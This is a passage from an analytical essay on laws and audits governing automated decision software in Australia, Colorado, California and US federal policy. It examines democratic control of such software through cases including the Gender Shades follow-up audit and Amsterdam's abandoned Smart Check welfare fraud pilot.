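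That last power could produce something close to a public audit, depending on how much the Ombudsman published. The Ombudsman's 2017 review of Robodebt did not settle whether the scheme was legal, so the bill would work best if it required the Ombudsman to check each system's legal basis as well as its procedures.

Kate Chaney MP's statement on the bill, *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026), describes a recent failure. For most of a year, an algorithm determined older people's aged care funding, and staff could not override its mistakes. The government changed this after complaints, an Ombudsman investigation and pressure from the Senate. Chaney objects that the fix covers only aged care, and only results that are "clearly incorrect".

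The government accepted the commission's call for reform in 2023 and consulted on a framework from late 2024, but it had not introduced its own bill when Chaney introduced hers. *No more Robodebt*, an article in the doctors' newspaper The Medical Republic, reports that the government still had not committed to safeguards for these tools. Its policy on AI in government requires agencies to assess some uses, but the policy is not law, and a simple averaging formula might not count as AI. Chaney's bill covers automation more generally. Private members' bills rarely pass in Australia without government support, so the bill's main effect may be to push the government to act.

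### Colorado's repealed AI Act

In 2024 Colorado passed the first broad American law on high-risk AI. It would have required developers and deployers to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, and deployers to run risk-management programmes and write impact assessments. The state could have asked to see the assessments, but deployers would not have had to publish them.

The law never took effect. The state legislature delayed it from February to June 2026. After a federal lawsuit challenged it, the state's attorney general said he would not enforce it that summer, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler. On 14 May 2026 the governor signed a replacement, SB 26-189. Robert Rodriguez, the state senator who sponsored the original law, called it "pretty aggressive" (CBS News, 2026). The law firm Davis Polk notes that the new law drops the duty of care, the risk-management programmes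 and the impact assessments.

The remaining requirements are mostly rights for individuals, set out in the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*. A deployer must tell people that it uses the software, and a prominent public notice is enough. Within 30 days of an unfavourable decision, it must give the person a plain-language description of the decision and the software's part in it. The person can then correct inaccurate data and ask for a human review. The reviewer must consider the primary evidence, have authority to change the decision, and not simply default to the software's output.

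These rights have limits. The deployer must offer human review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". Like Loomis, people can correct their data but not a score or prediction. The deployer may withhold trade secrets if it says it is doing so.

Colorado's act covers a much wider range of software than New York's law. Software counts if its output is more than a trivial factor in the decision and affects the outcome. In the earlier example of two employers, the one that gave a score a third of the weight would fall outside New York's law but not Colorado's. But the act excludes advertising and activities related to fraud prevention, so an agency could argue that it doesn't cover a fraud system like Michigan's. The act covers decisions about public benefits, but it defines a deployer as a person "doing business in Colorado", which leaves some doubt about whether it binds state agencies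 at all.

Only the attorney general can enforce these duties. Until 2030, companies usually get 60 days to fix a violation before facing a lawsuit. The legislature gave the attorney general's department $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work would take less than half of one employee's time. The act doesn't require the department to test systems, and it could hardly test many on that budget.

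Colorado's attorney general published an interim draft of the rules on 6 October and must adopt final rules by 1 January 2027. Consumer groups, including the EPIC privacy centre, urged him to strengthen the rules, while business groups asked him to narrow them. A pending legal challenge by the AI company xAI could delay the law's start date, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

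### California's privacy rules and SB 947

California's new privacy rules on automated decisions also apply from 1 January 2027. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) compares them with Colorado's law. California's rules cover only larger companies and those that handle a lot of personal data. They require a more detailed notice before use than Colorado's law does, and companies must generally let people either opt out of the software or appeal to a human who can overturn its decision.

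But the rules apply only when software makes a significant decision without human involvement. A company is exempt if a trained employee analyses the output along with other relevant information and has the authority to change the decision. Outsiders cannot easily check whether the employee actually does this analysis. Companies must also write risk assessments, but they need not publish them, and the state's privacy agency receives only a summary unless it asks for more.

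California's SB 947, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 30 September 2026, covers discipline and dismissal but not hiring. From July 2027, employers in the state, including state and local government, may not rely solely on software to discipline or dismiss someone. Under the signed text in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), employers who rely "primarily" on software must have a person corroborate the decision, and they may not use the software's output if that person can't corroborate it or finds it misleading. The employee then gets a written notice and can ask for a description of the data the software used.

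The corroboration may be weak. Reviewers can use personnel files, witness interviews or examples of the employee's work, but they can also use the data that produced the output. If a scanner breaks, for example, a warehouse system may flag the worker for long periods without scanning a parcel, and a reviewer who looks only at the scanner's log will find the same gaps. *No Robo Bosses Act* (SmarterArticles, 2026), a blog post on the law, makes a similar criticism and notes that Amazon already let supervisors override its automatic warnings in 2019.

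The law handles disputes about its scope better than New York's does. Once someone shows in a case that an employer used software in a disciplinary decision, the employer must prove either that it didn't primarily rely on the software or that it followed the rules. An employer can't avoid liability just because outsiders don't know how much weight it gave a score. However, only the state's Labor Commissioner or a public prosecutor can bring such a case, and the civil penalty is $500 per violation. CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) shows that earlier versions of the bill let workers sue and gave them a copy of the past year's data instead of a description.

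In hiring, California relies mainly on its existing discrimination law, which regulators say applies fully to automated tools. PYMNTS's *California Tightens Scrutiny of AI Hiring Tools Amid Reports of Racial Bias* (2026) describes a Stanford study of more than four million applications to 150 employers, all screened by one company's software. The researchers estimated that about 40,000 more applications from qualified Black and Asian candidates would have advanced if the software had recommended all racial groups at equal rates. A rejected applicant acting alone could not have found that gap and sued over it.

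### Federal rules and attempts to override the states

An April 2025 memorandum from the White House budget office sets rules for US federal agencies' use of "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. It gave agencies a year to test such systems, write impact assessments, monitor results and offer a way to appeal, or else stop using them. Someone in the agency who didn't work on the system must review the assessment. An agency's chief AI officer can waive the requirements. Agencies publish yearly lists of their AI uses, but not necessarily the assessments or test results.

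No similar federal law covers companies in general. Democrats in Congress introduced the Algorithmic Accountability Act in 2019, 2022, 2023 and 2025, but it has never passed. Recent versions would require large companies to assess the impact of systems they use for important decisions and send summaries to the Federal Trade Commission, which would publish some of the information. Even under this bill, companies would mostly examine themselves, although the commission could compare their summaries and notice which companies had not sent one.

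Recent federal efforts have focused on stopping states from regulating AI. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, President Trump signed an executive order creating a task force to sue states over their AI laws. In June 2026 two House members, one from each party, published a draft bill that would override some state laws for three years (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)). According to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026), the override would apply to laws on developing AI. Rules on how an employer uses a score might therefore remain in force, though courts would have to decide where development ends and use begins.

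In July the Trump administration proposed further action against state AI laws and singled out Colorado's ban on "algorithmic discrimination", which the state had already repealed (Sequeira, 2026, *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*). EPIC has opposed each of these moves and argues that neither a president nor a federal agency can erase a state law (Broadband Breakfast, 2026, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*). Congress can override state laws, so the draft bill is probably a more serious threat to them than the executive order.

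### The objections to these laws

Businesses object first to the cost. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) writes for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce that Colorado has published no estimate of what its rules would cost businesses. The Chamber wants at least twelve months between the final rules and the first duties. The attorney general has promised only to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" at first, and that promise doesn't bind later decisions.

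The request for more time is fair, since the final rules may appear only weeks before the law takes effect. A cost estimate would also be useful, but it should include the cost of leaving systems unchecked. Michigan's false fraud findings cost the state about $41 million in refunds and a settlement. A small company with a simple tool is in a different position, but Colorado makes no exception for it, unlike California's privacy rules.

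The second objection is vagueness. The Chamber wants a narrower rule on when to presume that software materially influenced a decision, because companies can't comply if they don't know whether the law covers them. But a narrow test can be as easy to avoid as New York's. Colorado's law lets the attorney general publish examples and presumptions, which can clarify a broad definition without making the law as easy to avoid. SB 947's rule on the burden of proof is another solution.

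Critics also say that these laws discourage innovation. The law firm Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation* reports fears in the technology industry that companies would avoid Colorado because of the 2024 act. Nobody can test that prediction, because the act never took effect. Canada's government has used hundreds of AI systems since its directive became compulsory, but this is weak evidence against the critics because many departments may have ignored the directive.

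Newsom made a narrower version of this complaint when vetoing SB 947's predecessor in October 2025. HR Dive, a news site for personnel managers, quotes his objection that the bill imposed "unfocused notification requirements" on businesses using "even the most innocuous tools". His objection has merit, because a notice about a harmless scheduling tool costs money and protects nobody. Even when a tool is harmful, a notice doesn't reveal the harm. Requiring tests only for systems with serious effects would burden fewer companies and find more faults, though each test would cost more than a notice.

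The Trump administration's objection is about discrimination law. In a December 2025 executive order, it warned that Colorado's original act might force AI models to produce false results to avoid unequal effects on different groups. This argument applies more to some pass marks than to audits. A company that only has to publish its selection rates can defend a gap between groups without changing its software. But if it must reach a ratio of 0.80, it may have to change the software even when the gap reflects a real difference in qualifications, unless the law lets it justify the gap, as the 1978 federal guidelines do.

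## Do public audits give citizens control over the algorithms used on them?

Most of the rights described so far belong to the person the software scored. That person wants a correct decision, and a hearing or an explanation can help them get one. Other citizens have a different interest in the software, because officials use it in their name and pay for it with their taxes. They may want to decide what it looks for, how many mistakes are tolerable, or whether the government should have it at all.

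A government can achieve justice or democratic control without the other. In the example of the city that suspends 1,000 tenants' rent payments, hearings could restore every payment the city stopped by mistake without giving voters a say in whether to suspend payments on suspicion. Democratic control doesn't guarantee justice either, since an elected parliament passed the law behind the Dutch childcare scandal.

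American administrative law lets people contest decisions about them in hearings and influence draft rules through public comment. Citron argues that each process makes up for the other's limits, partly because a public rule can settle questions that people would otherwise raise in case after case. A public audit might help with both, since a tenant can use an error rate as evidence and a voter can use it to judge the policy.

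### How a policy can escape debate

After a legislature votes for better fraud detection, someone still has to choose what the software predicts, which records it uses and how high a score triggers an investigation. Those choices determine how many honest people officials will investigate for each real mistake they find, a kind of question legislators normally debate. But because the choices look technical, programmers often make them, as they did with Colorado's benefit rules.

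When an agency buys its software, people outside the government may make the design choices. Deirdre Mulligan and Kenneth Bamberger, in *Procurement as Policy* (2019), point out that agencies usually buy machine learning systems through the same process as office equipment. Purchasing rules are meant to secure a good price and fair competition between suppliers, and they don't give the public a say in what the product should do. Mulligan and Bamberger want agencies to recognise when a design choice amounts to policy, involve experts and the public in that choice, and buy systems that staff can question.

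Calo and Citron (2021), in *The Automated Administrative State*, think automation can undermine the case for having agencies at all. Agencies justify their power partly by their expertise and ability to adapt, and they give up both when they hand decisions to software they don't understand. In Idaho, for example, a hearing official felt unqualified to question a budget tool's result. Calo and Citron want agencies to adopt a tool only when it strengthens the reasons for trusting them with power, but they do not want to ban the technology.

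The law professor Cary Coglianese is more optimistic, and suggests that algorithms could prove "more faithful agents of democratic institutions" because of their mathematical properties. He has a point, since a caseworker can quietly ignore a policy, whereas a designer has to write down a goal before a computer can pursue it. But software pursues only the goal it is given, so the argument works only if someone with democratic authority chose that goal.

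### Reasons that citizens could accept

In *Algorithmic Accountability and Public Reason* (2018), Reuben Binns borrows a test from political philosophy, the principle of public reason. It requires people who exercise power over others to justify doing so with reasons that all reasonable people could accept, whatever their religion or way of life. Suppose a lender refuses a loan because of a correlation in its data. The applicant can ask why the correlation is good evidence and why it is fair to act on it, and the lender cannot answer either question just by saying that a computer found the correlation.

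In *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2024), Seth Lazar argues that the powerful owe explanations to the whole political community as well as to the people they decide about. Citizens need to be able to tell whether officials are following a proper procedure and have the authority to act, and they can't if nobody can explain the software. A private letter to each refused applicant would not meet this duty, but a public audit could meet part of it.

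In *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, Stone and Mittelstadt warn against confusing legitimacy with public acceptance, fairness, accuracy, expertise or efficiency. They draw instead on theories of what makes a state legitimate, such as consent, public reason and democratic authorisation. If they are right, a system could pass every test described so far and still be illegitimate because nobody entitled to approve it had done so. Their warning also seems to count against Calo and Citron's argument, which relies heavily on expertise.

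But public reason may rule out too little. Nearly everyone accepts that preventing fraud is a good reason to check benefit claims, but that reason could support checking one claim in a hundred or half of them. Cathy O'Neil, who co-wrote the mathematicians' letter, discussed a similar choice in Cato Unbound's *Why We Need Accountable Algorithms*. A group in California was designing software to decide which reports of child abuse deserved a visit. A false alarm could take a child from a harmless family, and a missed case could leave a child with an abuser. O'Neil argued that society, not data scientists, should decide how many false alarms are worth one missed case, and that data scientists should translate that choice into code and monitor whether the software follows it.

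O'Neil therefore wanted a conversation about rules and morals, open to everyone, before the technical one. An auditor can help by counting each kind of mistake, so people know what they are choosing between.

### Doubts about transparency

Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford's *Seeing Without Knowing* (2018) lists ten limits of transparency. Publishing information achieves little if its readers have no power to act on it. A large release can hide the important facts. People can see inside a system without understanding it, and the system may have changed by the time they look. Transparency can also leave oversight to individuals who have neither the time nor the training for it.

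New York's hiring law sets no penalty for even a terrible audit result, which supports the point that readers need power to act on an audit. But readers without that power can still give evidence to someone who has it, as researchers in New York did for the State Comptroller.

Ragnedda and Ruiu worry about audits that begin after an institution has chosen its goal. They describe a risk of "bias laundering", in which officials turn a political choice into a technical target, an auditor measures the system against that target, and the audit gives the choice authority in the eyes of the public. This can happen without anyone intending it. The mathematicians' boycott was based partly on a similar objection to police software.

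Ragnedda and Ruiu want auditors to ask who chose the system's goal and to report who controls the data and the model, who gains, who bears the errors, and whether people can get a bad decision corrected. An agency might save money, for example, by making claimants spend hours proving their innocence, and an auditor should count those hours as a burden the system imposes. When a public body buys software, the contract should guarantee independent testing and access to records of changes and incidents. It should also specify whether the buyer can change supplier without losing essential data.

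These questions would improve most audits, and they fit into assessments that many governments already require. But an institution could answer all of them on paper, consult the people affected and go ahead anyway. To prevent that, those people would need real power over the decision.

### Does publicity change what companies do?

Publicity might still push a system's owner to improve it. The best-known evidence comes from *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019), the follow-up to *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru's audit of face-analysis software. In August 2018, *Actionable Auditing* retested software from the three original companies and tested software from two that the first audit had not named. It used the same photographs of members of parliament, which nobody had shared with the companies, so the companies could not simply have trained their software on the test.

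| Company named in *Gender Shades* | Overall error, May 2017 | Overall error, August 2018 | Gap between groups, May 2017 | Gap between groups, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.2% | 0.5% | 20.8 points | 1.5 points |
| Face++ | 9.9% | 1.6% | 33.7 points | 3.6 points |
| IBM | 12.1% | 4.4% | 34.4 points | 16.7 points |

The gap is the difference between the software's highest and lowest error rates among four groups: darker-skinned women, darker-skinned men, lighter-skinned women and lighter-skinned men. In 2018, Amazon and Kairos, which were not named in the first audit, did worse than the companies that were. Amazon's overall error rate was 8.7 percent and Kairos's was 6.6 percent. For darker-skinned women, their rates were 31.4 and 22.5 percent.

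In *Actionable Auditing, Revisited*, a revised version of the paper, Raji and Buolamwini (2022) argue that naming several competitors at once was effective because when one company fixes its product, its rivals look worse until they do the same. IBM released a new version first, and Microsoft and Face++ followed about four months later, within a day of each other.

The study can't prove that publicity caused the improvement. Buolamwini and Gebru didn't choose the named companies at random. They picked them partly for their market share and influence, and large companies might have improved anyway. Raji and Buolamwini also had no 2017 results for Amazon and Kairos, which may have been improving just as fast from a worse start. Kairos had discussed *Gender Shades* in public, so the publicity had reached it too. The error rate for lighter-skinned men was already close to zero, so the fact that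 it barely changed is only weak evidence that the companies were responding to the audit.

Still, within seven months all three companies had improved their software most for the group that the audit highlighted. Publicity probably had some effect, but on a fault that engineers could fix and customers might mind. It did not determine what the software should be used for. In June 2020, during the protests over George Floyd's killing, IBM stopped selling general-purpose facial recognition and Amazon suspended police use of its service for a year. The companies made these decisions themselves and could reverse them without asking the public.

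### Amsterdam's attempt to build a fair fraud detector

Amsterdam came much closer to giving the public a say. When someone applies for welfare there, a caseworker decides whether investigators should look at the application. Investigators can demand bank records and visit the applicant's home, and more than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, software that would choose which applications to investigate instead. The city hoped to investigate fewer people, save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 people out of debt collection, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a joint investigation by MIT Technology Review, the newsroom Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw.

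Officials took unusual care with the model. They chose a type that shows how much each factor contributes to a score. The final version used 15 factors, such as the applicant's assets and earlier benefits, and left out sex, nationality, age and postcode. Officials assessed its effects on privacy and human rights, consulted outside experts and paid the consulting firm Deloitte €35,000 to review it. *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the national Algorithm Register, describes three human checks. One employee would confirm that a flagged application needed investigating, a second would investigate it, and a third would decide whether to pay.

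The city also consulted its Participation Council, a body of up to 15 welfare recipients and representatives of interest groups. After several meetings, the council advised the city in March 2022 to stop. According to Openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research site, the council objected that it was discriminatory to treat people as riskier because of their year of birth. It also considered it disproportionate to process so much personal data to find a few irregular applications, since only about 3 percent were fraudulent, and objected that the city was using algorithms on citizens' data without transparency or democratic control. Officials removed age and some other factors but carried on, and the council stopped taking part.

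In May 2022 the city's analysts tested the first version on recent applications, with no consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives the results by nationality.

| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, among all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, among those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
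| Wrongly flagged, among those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model looks biased against foreigners in the first three rows and against Dutch people in the last. Officials chose the second row as their standard to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. That is defensible, but it is also the kind of political choice that O'Neil wanted everyone to discuss. Amsterdam's elected city council did not vote on Smart Check before the pilot. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green member, learned of the project in the month the pilot was due to start, and felt that the council was just "being informed".

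To correct the bias, the analysts changed how much each past case counted and retrained the model. Among applicants with a non-Western nationality, they gave less weight to cases that had needed investigation and more to those that had not, and they did the opposite for Western nationalities. In tests, this nearly closed the gap between the two groups. But it widened the gap in false alarms between full-time parents and other applicants, which the city had not checked. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, warned that fixing one group's results could leave smaller groups, such as migrant women, worse off without anyone noticing.

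### The live pilot

In mid-2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through Smart Check. The journalists found that it mostly led to more investigations and was hardly better than caseworkers at finding applications that needed investigating. The bias had also reversed. The model was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than foreign ones, and 22 percent more likely to wrongly flag women than men.

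The model failed partly because more than half of the past cases used to train it had needed investigation, while caseworkers flagged only about 7 percent of people in practice. As a result, it greatly overestimated how many people needed investigation. A higher cut-off score would have reduced false alarms. Lighthouse Reports found it harder to explain why the bias changed direction.

The city's own account, on Openresearch.amsterdam, is more favorable. It says the evaluation concluded that Smart Check appeared to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false alarms, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. The accounts also differ on whether caseworkers screened the same applications during the pilot, which a direct comparison would require. Both accounts could be right about bias. Suppose half of the 1,600 applicants were women, and the model wrongly flagged 10 percent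 of the men and 12.2 percent of the women. The rate for women would be 22 percent higher, but in a group of this size the difference could easily be due to chance.

*Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State* (van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes) argues that Rotterdam could have identified the bias in its welfare algorithm before using it, by questioning the categories and their history. Amsterdam did question its categories and removed the obvious ones. Its experience better fits the view of the researcher Hilde Weerts, who told Cursor in *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination* that people can only really establish discrimination after it has happened. If so, a city that wants to be sure whether its algorithm discriminates has to experiment on real applicants, which is a reason to keep any pilot small and perhaps not to start one.

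### What stopped Smart Check?

In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, told the city council that he was stopping the pilot. He had required the city to rule out unintended discrimination, and it could not. The project team had wanted about another year to improve the model. Council members held a technical session on the evaluation in March 2024 and endorsed his decision in April. By then the project had cost roughly €500,000, not counting Deloitte's fee.

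The journalists' audit can't have been the cause, because they published it in June 2025. The expectation of outside scrutiny may have helped, since the city had disclosed its documents to the journalists early in 2023 and put Smart Check in the public register that spring.

Participation alone did not stop the project either. The recipients asked for it to end 20 months before it did, and in the meantime the city used their advice to improve the model they had rejected. According to Openresearch.amsterdam, the final decision reflected the Participation Council's concerns, but the city discontinued the council in 2024.

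The city's bias test gave Groot Wassink a reason to stop, but he also had a political motive. He later said that if a pilot had shown enormous bias, other parties "would have rightly criticized me". Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* also attributes the decision to growing political pressure. Earlier that month, De Zwart had recommended stopping. An official under less political pressure might have taken an inconclusive result as permission to continue.

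An audit gave welfare recipients influence only because Smart Check failed a test that the city had already agreed to take seriously. If the pilot had shown equal error rates and better detection, the city would probably have kept the system and again overruled the recipients' objection to being profiled at all. De Zwart asked why Amsterdam didn't build software to find people who were entitled to welfare and hadn't applied, a question that would never have come up in a bias test of a fraud detector.

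Stopping also meant that the city went back to relying on its caseworkers, who its own earlier analysis had found were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch applicants. In a 2024 draft letter to the city council, Gemeente Amsterdam's *Afdoening motie 780 van het lid Veldhuyzen van de Lijst Ahmadi-Veldhuyzen*, officials accepted that they could not fully prevent human bias. They planned to add random checks to those based on suspicion, to see whether bias affected whom they investigated. According to the Pulitzer Center, the city has repeatedly postponed a promised report on the subject.

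### Full publication or a confidential report?

Amsterdam's openness was rare. Reporters spent two years seeking the data, model and code of another European city's welfare system for an earlier investigation, Lighthouse Reports' *A detailed explainer on what we did and how we did it*. Officials who resist such requests often say applicants would game the system. Someone with Smart Check's model and its cut-off score of 0.56 could indeed work out how much of their savings to leave off the form. But factors the city could check in its own records, such as earlier benefits, would be harder to manipulate.

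The risk of gaming is a reason to keep a model's exact weights confidential, but a much weaker reason to hide an audit's findings. Knowing that a model wrongly flags women more often than men doesn't help anybody conceal savings. A list of the model's factors, even without their weights, reveals more than the findings do, but citizens need that list to debate the policy. The Participation Council could object to the use of year of birth only because officials had shown its members the variables.

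Privacy limits publication too. European data protection law barred the city from giving journalists the individual records. Instead, the journalists wrote tests, officials ran them on the real data, and the city returned only the totals for each group. This protected applicants, but the journalists had to trust the city's results. When the city reran parts of its earlier analysis, it could not fully reproduce the results. The journalists saw no sign of tampering, and a regulator with access to the records could have checked. Even totals can expose people in very small groups. If a table shows that the city flagged all three applicants of some nationality, anyone who knows one of them learns that the city flagged that person.

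A confidential report to a regulator avoids these problems and may encourage suppliers to be candid, since those in the GovAI Coalition study were reluctant to put technical details on public forms. But citizens then have to trust the regulator to understand the report and act on it. Robodebt carried on despite a series of unpublished tribunal rulings against it. Voters would also be unable to judge the regulator without seeing the findings.

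*Gender Shades* kept its findings confidential for a limited time. The researchers sent them to the companies on 19 December 2017, without naming any company in the paper, and the press named them 52 days later. Computer security researchers use the same method to give a company time to fix a flaw before criminals learn of it. This method suits a faulty product better than a faulty benefits system, because a family whose payments have stopped may not be able to wait 52 days.

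For most high-impact systems, it is better to publish the standard, factors, error counts and method, and to let a regulator see the individual records and exact weights. Somebody also has to keep the published information current. Amsterdam last changed its register entry for Smart Check in September 2025, almost two years after the pilot failed. The entry lists the system as out of use, but still describes it as fairer and more accurate than the city's staff and gives no results from the pilot.
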